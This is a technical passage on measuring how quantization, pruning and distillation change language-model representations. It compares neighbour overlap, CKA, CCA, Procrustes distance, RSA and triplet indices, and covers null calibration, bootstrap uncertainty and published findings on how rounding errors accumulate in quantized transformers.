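A distilled student has no record of where its layers came from, so it is natural to start by matching layers by relative depth. Layer 6 of a 24-layer student would be paired with layer 8 of a 32-layer teacher, since both are a quarter of the way through. But this correspondence is only approximate. Layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B is 31% of the way through the model, while the Gemma layer that shared seven neighbours with it is 48% of the way through. When Wolfram and Schein compared the 80 layers of Llama-3.1-70B with the 32 layers of Mistral-7B, the early layers matched almost one to one, but many middle layers of the larger model corresponded to only a few in the smaller one.

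Wolfram and Schein therefore use a band of plausible matches. If the deeper model has n layers and the shallower one has m, layer j of the shallower model may correspond to any layer from j to j + n − m of the deeper one. For the student's layer 6, these are the teacher's layers 6 to 14. The analyst can report the average overlap across the band, or can choose the best match on one set of inputs and measure the overlap on a different set, so that the choice does not inflate the measured overlap.

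### Pooling, centring and near-ties

A language model produces a vector for every token, and the analyst has to turn these into one vector per input. Wolfram and Schein use the last token's vector. Koepke and colleagues average the vectors of all the tokens, leaving out the padding that makes texts equally long. The last token's vector depends heavily on how the text ends. For example, many of the ice-climbing text's neighbours at layer 10 ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter.

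Averaging can also hide errors from compression. If rounding moves the vectors of 100 tokens by similar amounts in unrelated directions, their average moves only about a tenth as far as each vector does. The averaged vectors could then keep their neighbours while the last-token vectors lose many of theirs. It is better to compare whichever vectors the application uses, or to try both if there is no specific application.

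Koepke and colleagues follow Huh and colleagues in capping unusually large activations before computing similarities, so that a few coordinates don't dominate the result. In a study of quantization, though, much of the damage may occur in those coordinates, so the analyst should also compute the overlap without the cap.

Centring subtracts each column's average over the probe set. It matters for cosine similarity, which can change when every vector moves by the same amount. Take three inputs at (1, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 1). The first input's nearest neighbour by cosine similarity is the second. If compression adds (0, 10) to all three, its nearest neighbour becomes the third. Centring each model's vectors separately removes the shift, and the first input's nearest neighbour is then the third both before and after compression. A common shift may still affect later layers, so if the centred and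 uncentred overlaps differ a lot, the analyst should report both.

Even after these choices, overlap treats a neighbour that slips from tenth to eleventh place the same as one that drops to 900th. Shi and colleagues show that the lost overlap counts only how many neighbours leave the list. They also show that an input keeps all its neighbours if the gap between its k-th and (k+1)-th smallest squared distances is more than twice the largest change in any of its squared distances.

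This condition is hard to meet. Shi and colleagues estimate that at k = 10 the eleventh squared distance is typically only a few percent larger than the tenth. If the two are 1.00 and 1.03, the condition holds only when every squared distance from that input changes by less than 0.015. Adding inputs to the probe set narrows the gap, so the same compression error can replace more neighbours.

The analyst can tell near-ties from larger changes by looking for the original ten neighbours among the compressed model's twenty nearest. If nearly all of them are there, most of the neighbours that left the top ten fell only slightly in rank.

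### What unrelated representations would score

Even unrelated representations share some neighbours by chance. An input in a probe set of n has n − 1 possible neighbours, and k of them are on its list in the original model. If the other representation is unrelated, each of the k inputs on its list has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being on the original list too. The expected number of shared neighbours is therefore k × k/(n − 1). Dividing by k gives the chance level:

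expected overlap = k/(n − 1)

For k = 10 neighbours and n = 1,000 inputs, the overlap expected by chance is k/(n − 1) = 10/999, or about 0.01. This is an average of about one shared neighbour for every ten inputs. The formula doesn't depend on layer width, so wide and narrow models have the same chance level.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the chance level of CKA grows roughly as d/n, where d is the width and n is the number of inputs. With many dimensions and few inputs, two unrelated representations almost always have some directions in common. In the paper's simulations with random data, the CKA of unrelated representations approached 0.8 at the largest ratios of width to inputs, while neighbour overlap stayed below 0.1.

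Shi and colleagues give an exact version for linear CKA, the standard form, when one model's inputs are in random order:

expected CKA = √(P × P′)/(n − 1)

P and P′ are the effective dimensions of the two representations, roughly the number of directions across which each one spreads its variation. If both are 200 and n is 1,000, the chance level of CKA is 0.2, twenty times that of neighbour overlap at k = 10. Quantization keeps the width and often changes the effective dimension only a little. Deleting columns can reduce the effective dimension substantially, which lowers the chance level, so CKA may fall partly for that reason.

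Searching for the best match among many layers raises scores further. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs of layers. With k = 10 and n = 1,000, the overlap of unrelated representations averages 0.010, with a standard deviation of about 0.001 if the inputs' scores are independent. The highest overlap among 1,024 independent pairs would then be about 0.013. In real models, adjacent layers resemble each other, so the inflation is smaller, but deeper models still have more chances to get a high score.

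The inflation is worse for CKA, because the search tends to pick the layers with the highest chance level. In a study of compression, the search can also hide a real change. If layer 20 of the compressed model now resembles layer 17 of the original, the best-match score may still be high even though layer 20 no longer does what it used to.

### Null calibration

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a procedure that works for any similarity score with a known maximum. For neighbour overlap, the steps are as follows.

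1. Compute the overlap between the two representations in the usual way, and call it s.
2. Shuffle the rows of one representation, so that each input's vector in one model is paired with the vector of a random input in the other. Compute the overlap again, and repeat this with 200 different shuffles.
3. Put s and the 200 shuffled scores in one list and sort it from lowest to highest. The critical value, τ, is the 191st of the 201 values, because 95% of 201 is 190.95, which rounds up to 191.
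4. Rescale the original score:

calibrated score = (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

Shuffling leaves the distances within each model unchanged and breaks only the link between the models. The shuffled scores therefore show what the two representations would score if they were unrelated. Calibration keeps a perfect score at 1. If the representations are unrelated, the calibrated score is above zero at most 5% of the time.

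The same shuffles give a p-value. With 200 shuffles, the minimum Gröger and colleagues recommend, the analyst counts the shuffled scores that are at least as high as s, adds one, and divides by 201. The smallest possible p-value is therefore about 0.005. Each shuffle takes little computation because it only relabels the neighbours and needs no new search. On a graphics card from 2017, 200 shuffles took 52 milliseconds per pair of layers.

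The guarantee assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. Sentences from the same document are not, because they tend to resemble each other. For grouped inputs like these, Gröger and colleagues advise shuffling only within groups or moving whole groups together.

If analysts report the best of many layer pairs, they have to repeat the whole search for each shuffle. They apply the same shuffle to every layer of one model, compute the overlap for all pairs and keep the highest score. They then set the critical value from these highest scores. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the best only partly corrects for the inflation caused by choosing among many pairs.

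Shi and colleagues found that this version can be too strict for some layers when used on CKA, because CKA's chance level differs between layers and the layers with the highest chance level determine the critical value. For the LLaMA-1 models, calibration turned an upward trend of CKA with model size (0.68) into a downward one (−0.85), so they consider it still open whether larger models converge in their overall geometry. Neighbour overlap largely avoids the problem of differing chance levels because its chance level is the same for all layers. A debiased version of CKA also avoids it, because its expected value under shuffling is zero.

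### A harmless change as the reference

Chance is the wrong baseline for comparing a model with its compressed copy, because the two are plainly related and will almost certainly score above it. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of an image model and a language model, and even these all scored significantly above chance. A compressed model that was no more similar to its original than the models in those pairs were to each other would be badly damaged.

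Calibration also barely changes high overlaps. With k = 10 and n = 1,000, τ is about 0.012, so an overlap of 0.90 becomes 0.899. Calibration can change CKA more, for example from 0.90 to 0.80 if τ is 0.5.

A more useful baseline is the overlap the model would lose to a change that does not matter. Koepke and colleagues use a baseline of this kind when they compare image models with language models, first measuring how well two image models agree with each other. Measured by RSA, the agreement between image and language models was only 51–58% of the agreement between the two image models.

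The simplest harmless change to use as a baseline for a compressed model is to run the original again with different numerical settings. Computers round at each step of a long sum, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions. That order can change with the hardware, the number of inputs processed together, or the kernel, the low-level routine that does the arithmetic. *The Integer Alibi* (2026) examines these rounding differences between kernels in 8-bit language models, where they are smaller than the step between adjacent numbers the format can store. It estimates how likely they are to change an output when the model's top candidates have nearly equal scores. Rounding differences should also be able to change the order of neighbours that are almost equally close.

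Repeating the compression gives another baseline. Many quantization and pruning methods use a small sample of text, called a calibration sample (unrelated to null calibration), to decide how to round or remove weights. Running the same method with a second sample shows how much of the result depends on the arbitrary choice of sample. Suppose the overlaps are as follows.

| Comparison | Overlap |
|---|---|
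| Original and a rerun with another kernel | 0.98 |
| Original and 4-bit version, first sample | 0.85 |
| Original and 4-bit version, second sample | 0.86 |
| The two 4-bit versions with each other | 0.87 |

In this invented example, numerical noise lowers the overlap by 0.02, and quantization lowers it by about another 0.12 or 0.13. A rival method with an overlap of 0.86 would have no clear advantage, because changing the text sample changes the score by as much as the difference between the methods. The last row shows that the two 4-bit versions disagree with each other almost as much as they disagree with the original. If quantization had moved the neighbours in the same way both times, that overlap would be close to 0.98. Most of the changes therefore depend on the text sample and are not a consistent effect of using 4 bits.

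The reference comparison has to use the same probe set, k, layers, pooling and centring as the main one. Near-ties and dense regions then lower both scores, so the difference between the scores is easier to attribute to compression. The analyst should also check that the change used in the reference comparison was harmless, meaning that the model's outputs stayed the same on almost all the probe inputs. For a model trained further after pruning, a fairer control is the original model after the same amount of training on the same text. This extra training is not a harmless change, but the control separates the effect of pruning from that of training.

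Rerunning the uncompressed model gives a strict baseline, because rounding weights to 4 bits causes much larger errors than changing the order of a sum. If the compressed model's neighbour overlap is lower than the rerun's, compression changed the representation by more than numerical noise, but this does not show that the change affects what the model does. A milder compression that leaves nearly all outputs unchanged is a useful second baseline, since it shows how many neighbours a model can lose without a visible effect.

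### Uncertainty and spread

The bootstrap estimates how much the mean overlap depends on which inputs are in the probe set. After computing a score for each of the n inputs, the program draws n scores at random with replacement and averages them. It repeats this 1,000 times, and the interval to report spans the middle 95% of the averages.

The program should resample the finished scores without recomputing the neighbour lists. If it resampled the vectors and searched again, repeated inputs would be at distance zero from their copies in both models, which would artificially raise the overlap. If the probe set contains several passages from each document, it should resample whole documents.

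This interval accounts for variation from the choice of queries but not from the choice of possible neighbours. It may also be too narrow, because inputs that are close together share many of the same neighbours. An analyst with plenty of data can check the interval by repeating the measurement on several separate probe sets of the same size.

When comparing two compressed versions, the program should use the same draws for both and compute the difference each time. Suppose the versions have mean overlaps of 0.93 and 0.94 on 1,000 inputs, and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.15. Each mean is uncertain by about 0.009 either way, so the two intervals overlap. But inputs that are difficult for one version are often difficult for the other. If the differences between the two versions' scores on each input have a standard deviation of 0.08, the gap of 0.01 is uncertain by only about 0.005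 either way and is probably real for inputs like these.

Scores from different layers are not independent either, because adjacent layers resemble each other. Wolfram and Schein tested whether layers at corresponding depths had higher overlaps than other layers. A test that treated every pair of layers as independent gave p-values no higher than 0.0000008. When they instead resampled the table of overlaps in blocks of five by five layers, which preserves this resemblance, the highest p-value rose to about 0.005. This still supports the conclusion that corresponding layers overlap more, but with much less certainty than the first test suggested.

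A mean also doesn't show how the losses are spread. A mean overlap of 0.90 at k = 10 could mean that every input lost one neighbour, or that one input in ten lost all its neighbours and the rest lost none. The second model might be much worse for some users. It helps to report the median, the 5th percentile and the share of inputs that lost more than half their neighbours, for both the compressed model and the harmless change. If 1% of inputs lose more than half their neighbours in a rerun and 8% do so after quantization, most of those 8% probably lost them because of quantization.

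## Other similarity measures and what each one misses

Unlike neighbour overlap, most other similarity measures use every pair of inputs, or every direction in which the activations vary, so they respond to different changes. In the formulas below, X and Y are the centred representations of the original and compressed models, respectively, and ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M.

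### Linear CKA and the six points

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA as a way to compare neural networks. For the linear version, the analyst takes the dot product of every pair of rows of X, which gives an n by n table, and does the same for Y. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables, treating each as one long list of numbers. An equivalent formula avoids the large tables:

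CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

With a single column, this is the squared correlation between the two lists of positions, so it is easy to work out for the earlier six-point example. The original positions were 0, 1, 3, 100, 101 and 103, and the compressed ones were 0, 2, 3, 100, 102 and 103. After centring, the squares of the positions sum to 15,009.33 in each model, and the products of matching positions sum to 15,008.67.

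CKA = (15,008.67 / 15,009.33)² = 0.9999

Yet two of the six inputs changed their nearest neighbour. This barely lowers CKA because the distance between the two group centres contributes 15,000 of the 15,009.33, and the spacing inside the groups only 9.33. As long as the groups keep their centres and their total spread, no rearrangement inside them can bring CKA below 0.9975. CKA computed on A, B and C alone is 0.86.

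Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) give a general version of this failure in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*. They shuffle the points inside one of two groups and show that CKA still approaches 1 as the groups move apart. If a probe set mixes computer code with news articles, a high CKA might mean little more than that the compressed model still separates the two.

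Neighbour overlap has the opposite weakness, because it can miss the movement of a whole group. In the earlier nine-point example, compression moved a third group from one end of the line to the other, and the overlap stayed at 1 for k = 1 and k = 2, while CKA fell to 0.25. Overlap also misses any change of distance that leaves the neighbour lists intact. If an input's tenth neighbour moves from distance 1 to distance 5 and its eleventh from 2 to 6, the overlap at k = 10 stays the same.

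### CCA, Procrustes distance and RSA

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. Their correlation is ρ₁. It then finds the most strongly correlated pair of sums that are uncorrelated with the first pair, which gives ρ₂, and repeats this until there are as many pairs as the width of the narrower layer. The score is the average of these correlations or of their squares.

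Applying an invertible linear map to the columns doesn't change the CCA score, because CCA can adjust its weights to compensate. This has some appeal, since the network's next layer could also undo such a map. But Kornblith and colleagues prove that once a layer is at least as wide as the number of inputs, any measure with this property gives every full-rank representation the same score. For CCA that score is 1, because a representation compared with itself scores 1. With 1,000 inputs and a layer 4,096 wide, CCA therefore can't distinguish one full-rank representation from another.

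Two variants of CCA reduce the influence of minor directions. SVCCA first drops the principal components along which the activations vary least, typically keeping enough to explain 99% of the variance. PWCCA keeps all the directions but gives more weight to those that account for more of the original activations. Its weights depend on individual neurons, so rotating a representation can change the score.

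Kornblith and colleagues tested these measures on ten image networks that they had trained from different random starting weights but were otherwise identical. For each layer, they checked whether the most similar layer in another network was the corresponding one. It was in 99.3% of cases with linear CKA, 15.1% with the better version of SVCCA, and 11.1% with PWCCA. On transformers, all the measures passed the test. The result matters less for a compressed model, because we usually know which layer of the original each of its layers corresponds to.

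Orthogonal Procrustes distance is the difference that remains after rotating or reflecting one representation to fit the other as closely as possible. If one representation is narrower, the analyst pads it with columns of zeros. Scaling both so that ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1 puts the distance between 0 and about 1.41.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience and measures the rank correlation between two models' pairwise distances. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) describes RSA as sensitive to rotation. That can be true with correlation distance, which first subtracts each row's mean, but not with Euclidean or cosine distance.

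| Measure | Formula | Unaffected by | Example of a change it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖) | Rotation, uniform scaling | Rearrangement inside distant groups (almost missed) |
| CCA | Average of ρᵢ² | Any invertible linear map | One axis stretched a hundredfold |
| SVCCA | CCA on the largest principal components | Rotation, uniform scaling | Changes confined to the dropped components |
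| PWCCA | Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ, with αᵢ the weight of direction i | Uniform scaling | One axis stretched a hundredfold |
| Procrustes distance | Smallest ‖X − YQ‖ over all orthogonal Q | Rotation, and uniform scaling if both norms are 1 | Rearrangement inside distant groups (almost missed) |
| RSA | Rank correlation of the two lists of distances | Rotation, uniform scaling | Any change that keeps the distances in the same order |

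The two small examples show how much the scores can differ. The last row gives the triplet index that Soares and colleagues propose. It compares each input with every pair of other inputs, and the score is the share of these comparisons in which the same member of the pair is closer to the input in both models.

| Measure | Six points, two nearest neighbours changed | Nine points, one group moved |
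|---|---|---|
| Neighbour overlap, k = 1 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Linear CKA | 0.9999 | 0.25 |
| Procrustes distance (0 is a perfect match) | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| RSA, Euclidean distance | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| Triplet index | 0.97 | 0.64 |

The triplet index responds to both changes, though only slightly to the first. If there are no ties, it equals 1 only when neighbour overlap is 1 at every k. For independent representations, the index is about 0.5, regardless of their width or the number of inputs. About 18,400 random triplets are enough to estimate it to within 0.01 with 95% probability, even for a collection of millions of inputs.

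Soares and colleagues also propose a quadruplet index, intended to detect changes of scale that the triplet index misses. It compares the distances within two separate pairs of inputs. In their example, four points lie at 0, 1, D and D + 2, where D is very large. Moving the last point to D + 1 lowers the quadruplet index from 1 to 1/3, while the triplet index stays at 1. But the quadruplet index drops only because the gap between the last two points shrinks to equal the gap between the first two. If the last point moved only to D + 1.5, the quadruplet index would also stay at 1.

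### Known weaknesses of CKA

CKA gives far more weight to directions with high variance. Suppose a representation has one direction with variance 100 and a hundred directions with variance 1, and compression replaces the hundred small ones with unrelated noise of equal variance. Half the total variance is now noise. With many inputs, CKA is 10,000/10,100, or about 0.99, because it weights each match between two directions by the product of their variances. CCA counts all 101 directions equally and gives about 0.01. The Procrustes distance is about 1.0, most of the way to its maximum.

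Something like this happens in real networks. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) cites work by Ding and colleagues in which removing low-variance components made a representation much less useful to a simple classifier but hardly changed CKA. This matters for quantization because rounding errors spread over many directions could do most of their damage in the low-variance ones.

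CKA can also fall when little important has changed. Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 random points from each of two cubes in 1,000 dimensions and slid one cube away from the other. Every point kept its position relative to the rest of its cube, yet CKA soon dropped below 0.2. They then shifted the representations of one class in a network trained to sort small photographs into ten classes, using a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA fell to nearly zero, although a single linear classifier could still sort both versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving the representation of just one image far enough also lowered CKA sharply.

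In another experiment, they retrained a network to keep its outputs while changing the CKA between its layers. Making the first and last layers look alike lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. They also arranged the table of layer-by-layer scores into pictures, including a Christmas tree and a goblin, and accuracy never fell below 85.3%, from an original 85.9%. Outliers are a more realistic worry here than deliberate distortion, since nobody rounds weights to manipulate CKA. A simple check is to recompute CKA without the few inputs that lie farthest from the average.

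Outliers can also distort neighbour overlap. When Soares and colleagues displaced 2% of inputs by increasing distances, CKA and neighbour overlap both fell almost to zero, while the triplet index stayed at about 0.94. They attribute the drop in overlap to using raw dot products to find neighbours, since a very long vector can then become a neighbour of many other inputs. Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance don't have this bias towards long vectors.

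The remaining problem is the high chance level of CKA when inputs are few and dimensions many. Murphy and colleagues give an approximate formula for random matrices. When both have width d, it simplifies to:

CKA of unrelated matrices ≈ d / (d + n + 1)

For a width of 4,096, this gives a chance level of 0.80 with 1,000 inputs, 0.29 with 10,000 and 0.04 with 100,000. Real activations usually have a lower effective dimension, which lowers the chance level, but it can still be substantial. Murphy and colleagues compared image networks with brain recordings from people looking at the same pictures. When the recordings were shuffled so that they no longer matched the pictures, ordinary CKA hardly changed.

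The diagonal of each table of dot products is part of the cause. Each diagonal entry is an input's dot product with itself, which is never negative, so the two diagonals agree even if the models have nothing in common. Debiased CKA corrects for this without the shuffles that null calibration needs, and it ranges from −1 to 1. In the brain study, it was about zero for the shuffled recordings.

### What CKA and CCA measure about linear readouts

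These criticisms concern CKA as a description of shape. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) show in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that it also describes which information a simple linear model could extract.

A linear readout uses a weighted sum of the activations to predict a target number for each input, such as its length in words. Suppose an analyst fits one readout to X and another to Y for the same target, with a penalty that keeps the weights small, and multiplies the two lists of predictions together to measure how well they agree. Harvey and colleagues prove that averaging this agreement over random targets, and normalising it, gives exactly linear CKA. If the penalty applies to the size of the predictions instead of the weights, the result is CCA with squared correlations.

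This explains why the two measures treat low-variance directions differently. Reading out such a direction takes large weights, which the penalty behind CKA discourages but the penalty behind CCA doesn't, so CCA counts low-variance directions as much as high-variance ones.

It also gives CKA a clearer meaning, but the problems that Davari and colleagues found remain. A network's later layers read out particular information, not random targets. That information can survive a sharp drop in the average agreement, as the ten classes did when one class moved. It can also be lost while the average stays high, if it depends on low-variance directions.

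Harvey and colleagues prove that if the Procrustes distance is small after suitable scaling, the average difference between readouts must be small too. That average can also be small when the Procrustes distance is large, if the models differ along many directions. A small Procrustes distance is therefore better evidence than a high CKA that compression preserved the representation. But measuring Procrustes distance reliably takes many more inputs than dimensions, because two unrelated representations can look alike when there are few inputs.

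### Geometric stability

Some analyses use only part of a layer, such as a selected set of neurons. *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) introduces Shesha, which measures how much the result depends on which part is used. To compute it, Raju randomly splits the coordinates of one representation into two halves and calculates the cosine distance between every pair of inputs in each half. Shesha is the rank correlation between the two lists of distances, averaged over 30 random splits. A value near 1 means the two halves give nearly the same ordering of distances.

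Shesha describes a single representation, so it can't show whether two models agree. An original and a compressed model could both score 0.9 and have completely different neighbours. Shesha also changes under rotation. Raju rotated a representation that scored 0.903 so that its coordinates became its principal components. Its score fell almost to zero, while CKA between the two versions was 1.000. A method such as QuaRot, which rotates a model before rounding its weights, could therefore change Shesha through the rotation alone.

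In Raju's paper, "PCA-coordinate compression" means writing each vector in terms of the leading principal components, not shrinking or quantizing the network. Across 948 such cases, Shesha was negatively correlated with CKA to the original (−0.47), whereas across 1,278 cases with other transformations the correlation was positive (0.75). Raju shows that Shesha can change even when every component that carries any variance is kept, so a drop doesn't necessarily mean that information was lost.

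Low stability doesn't imply a poor model either. DINOv2, an image model that adapts well to new tasks, ranked in the bottom quarter of 170 models for stability on five of six datasets. For compression, Shesha is most useful to someone who monitors a subset of neurons and wants to know how much the results depend on which neurons were chosen.

### Similar representations from different input features

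All these measures compare activations without examining how the network produces them. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) points out that RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance concern what a linear readout can extract, and that their inventors never meant them to show that two systems work the same way internally.

Two networks can produce similar activations while responding to different parts of an image. *a better index of similarity*, which describes one test of this, gives the hypothetical example of a network with a neuron that detects cats' ears and another with a neuron that detects cats' tails. Photographs that contain one usually contain the other, so the two neurons are active on the same photographs and CKA is high.

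Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you’ve trained one you’ve trained them all*, separate such features by image inversion. They start with a photograph from one class, such as a toucan, and a target photograph from another, such as a cat. They then adjust the pixels of the toucan photograph in small steps until the first network gives it nearly the same representation as the cat photograph. If that network recognises cats by their tails, the toucan should gain a cat's tail but not a cat's ears. They make many such images, run them through both networks and recompute CKA.

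Across nine image-network designs, CKA averaged 0.67 on ordinary photographs and was much lower on inverted images, so correlated features had inflated the original scores. But some of the drop may occur because inverted images are artificial. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) shows examples for ordinary networks in which the inverted image looks almost identical to the starting photograph. The first network evidently responds to faint patterns that a second network may never have learned to use.

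A compressed network gets its weights from the original, so it probably relies on much the same features, at least before any long retraining. Image inversion would be more informative for a distilled student, which may have learned to reach the same answers from different cues. The method is harder to apply to language models because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts.

Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich also compared image networks trained to resist adversarial changes, tiny alterations designed to cause mistakes. On the large ImageNet collection, networks with more of this training had more similar representations by four measures, but they agreed less often on what ordinary photographs showed. On two smaller datasets, most of the measures didn't show the same rise in similarity. For the most resistant ImageNet networks, global measures such as CKA gave higher similarity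 on the photographs where the predictions differed. Only Jaccard overlap was lower on those photographs, by less than one neighbour in ten.

### Which measures to report

Davari and colleagues advise using several measures, as do Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich. For a compressed model, a good set is neighbour overlap, debiased linear CKA and prediction disagreement. Overlap detects rearrangement among close inputs, which CKA can miss entirely, but it can miss movement of whole groups, which CKA detects. Prediction disagreement directly measures whether the answers changed, which the other two do not. Two further measures, eigenspace instability and PRISM, are more closely connected to changes in outputs than overlap or CKA.

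Procrustes distance is useful to add when there are far more inputs than dimensions, because it also responds to damage in the many low-variance directions that CKA gives little weight. CCA and its variants add little in this setting. They also need far more inputs than dimensions, and rounding noise in unimportant directions can dominate plain CCA.

Comparing overlap with CKA also helps in deciding what to check next. If overlap is low and CKA is high, the groups have probably survived while the arrangement within each has changed, and computing the overlap at a larger k will test this. If overlap is high and CKA is low, a few outliers or one displaced group may be responsible. If both are high and the models still disagree on many answers, the output layer is worth examining. In the networks that Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich studied, training new output layers on the same representations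 made the predictions agree more often.

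## What has been found in quantized and pruned networks

Few published studies measure neighbour overlap between a network and its own quantized or pruned version, so most of the evidence is indirect. Researchers have measured how rounding errors grow inside a network, how close inputs come to merging when activations lose precision, whether classes stay in compact clusters, and how far CKA falls. These results help predict neighbour overlap but cannot replace measuring it.

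### How rounding errors build up and partly cancel

Each block of a transformer adds an update to the vector it receives and passes on the sum. In a quantized model, the incoming vector already contains an error from earlier blocks, and the update adds a new one. Whether the total error grows depends on the angle between the two:

(error after)² = (error before)² + (new error)² + 2 × (dot product of the two errors)

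Suppose the inherited error has length 3 and the new one has length 2. If they are perpendicular, their dot product is zero and the total error is √13, or about 3.6. If the new error is at 120 degrees to the inherited one, it partly cancels it: the dot product is −3 and the total error is √7, or about 2.6. In this second case, the vector is closer to the original after the block than before it, even though the block added an error of its own.

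Chen and colleagues measured these terms in their 4-bit version of Qwen3-32B, which has 64 blocks. Over the first 48 blocks, the dot-product term cancelled 50.2% of the squared error that the blocks added. In a copy with random weights, the term never exceeded 0.16% of a block's new squared error, so the errors were almost perpendicular and accumulated with almost no cancellation.

To test whether this cancellation limits the error, they changed the direction of the new errors in blocks 17 to 48, where the effect is strongest. When they made each new error perpendicular to the inherited one without changing its length, the final error, relative to the length of the vector, became 2.94 times as large. When they instead reversed every new error that opposed the inherited one, it became 8.41 times as large. Both changes also moved the output probabilities much further from the original model's.

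Chen and colleagues split each new error into the part that rounding would cause with an undamaged input and the part that comes from the damaged input. The two parts were similar in size, but the second produced 99.9% of the cancellation. A trained block therefore tends to undo part of a disturbance in its input. Blocks acquire this tendency during training. In Pythia and OLMo, two model families with public checkpoints from different stages of training, the errors were nearly perpendicular at the start and mostly opposed each other by the end. The same pattern appeared when Chen and colleagues rounded activations instead of weights.

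The correction sometimes fails. Across several models and kinds of text, the quantized model's vector differed in length from the original's by more than half at some layer for about 0.28% of positions. Chen and colleagues left these positions out of their main error analysis. Including them lowered the average share of the error that cancelled from 50.4% to 30.4%. A mean overlap could easily hide such rare failures, which is another reason to report the worst-affected inputs separately.

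In the later blocks of Qwen3-32B, quantization error grew faster on worked maths problems than on web text, because the blocks' updates were larger relative to the vectors they modified. When Chen and colleagues scaled the updates on the maths problems to match those on web text, the final squared relative error fell by 48.8%. An analyst who probes only with web text may therefore underestimate how much quantization changes the neighbours of mathematical text in late layers.

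### From the final vector to the next token

Most of the remaining error is a change in direction, which accounted for 88.9% to 98.7% of the squared relative error, depending on the layer. The length of the final vector changed by only 3.7% on average. Even with no change in length, a turn of 12.5 degrees produces an error of about 22% of the vector's length, which seems large enough to disrupt the predictions.

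It has much less effect because a turn in a random direction barely changes the final vector's angle to any one token's vector. On average, that angle changes by about

turn × √(2 / (π × (d − 1)))

where d is the width. Qwen3-32B has a width of 5,120, so the formula divides the turn by about 90 and predicts a change of 0.14 degrees. The measured average was 0.16 degrees.

The same analysis shows why the highest-ranked tokens, whose vectors tend to be closer in direction to the final vector, are the most stable. A token's score is proportional to the cosine of the angle between its vector and the final vector. A small change in angle therefore changes the score by a percentage that grows with the tangent of the angle. For a token at 80 degrees, a random 12.5-degree turn changes the score by about 1.4% on average, and for a token at 88 degrees by about 7%. (Both figures leave out a small shrinkage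 that affects all the scores equally and so cannot change their order.)

This protection is only partial. The 4-bit model's top-ranked token differed from the original's at 10.7% of positions in web text, 12.7% in Wikipedia articles and 8.3% in maths problems. Nearly all of the small average loss of accuracy came from WinoGrande, a test of working out what a sentence refers to, where accuracy fell from 72.85% to 70.48%. Scores on two of the other tests rose slightly.

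### What these errors imply for neighbours

Chen and colleagues also report that 88.7% of the original model's ten highest-scoring tokens stayed in the top ten after quantization for web text, 84.9% for Wikipedia and 83.9% for maths. This is a kind of neighbour overlap, since the ten tokens are those whose vectors have the largest dot products with the final vector. It differs from comparing inputs with one another, where every vector changes, because the token vectors were not quantized and only the final vector changed.

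As a rough calculation for that case, suppose every input's final vector turns by 12.5 degrees in its own random direction. The cosine similarities between inputs would all shrink by the same factor, about 0.95, and this alone would not change the order of the neighbours. With 5,120 dimensions, the random error added to each similarity would typically be 0.004 or less. If an input's tenth and eleventh neighbours differed by 0.02 in cosine similarity, they would almost always stay in the same order, and only near-ties would swap.

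Real vectors turn by different amounts. In Qwen3-32B, the average turn ranged from 8.3 degrees on one collection of text to 16.5 degrees on another. If the directions are still assumed to be random, a candidate neighbour that turns by 16.5 degrees keeps about 3% less of its similarity to other inputs than one that turns by 8.3 degrees. In a mixed probe set, this could push some inputs out of many neighbour lists at once. The directions also may not be random, and errors concentrated in the directions that separate close inputs would change more neighbours. The calculation makes it plausible, but does not establish, that most neighbours survive 4-bit rounding at the final layer.

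### Rounding stored activations

Another way to study precision is to run the original model and round its activations afterwards. The weights stay unchanged, and rounding error at one layer doesn't affect the next. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) did this with several Llama and Qwen models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts came from a pool of 100,000 film reviews and web texts, cut to equal length, with duplicates removed.

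At each layer, von Strauss measured the distance from every prompt's last-token vector to its nearest neighbour. The margin was the 1st percentile of these distances, so it reflects the prompts with the closest neighbours. Von Strauss also counted collisions, which are pairs of different prompts with identical vectors. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had no collisions at full precision or 8 bits, but 1,713 at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. Relative to the average vector length, the margin shrank slightly at 8 bits and considerably more at 4 bits.

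The size of the rounding step determines when collisions become possible. If the two closest prompts are a distance m apart, they cannot merge unless at least one of them moves by m/2 or more. Rounding with a step of δ moves each coordinate by at most δ/2, so it moves a vector with d coordinates by at most √d × δ/2. Collisions are therefore impossible if

δ < m/√d

For this Llama model, d is 4,096, so √d is 64. Von Strauss set the step at each layer from the largest activation there, R. With that step, the condition holds at 8 bits if R is below about 2m, but at 4 bits only if R is below about m/8. The measured values were consistent with the 8-bit limit but violated the 4-bit limit in the deeper layers, where the collisions occurred. Failing the condition doesn't make a collision certain, because the condition assumes that every coordinate moves by the maximum amount in the worst direction.

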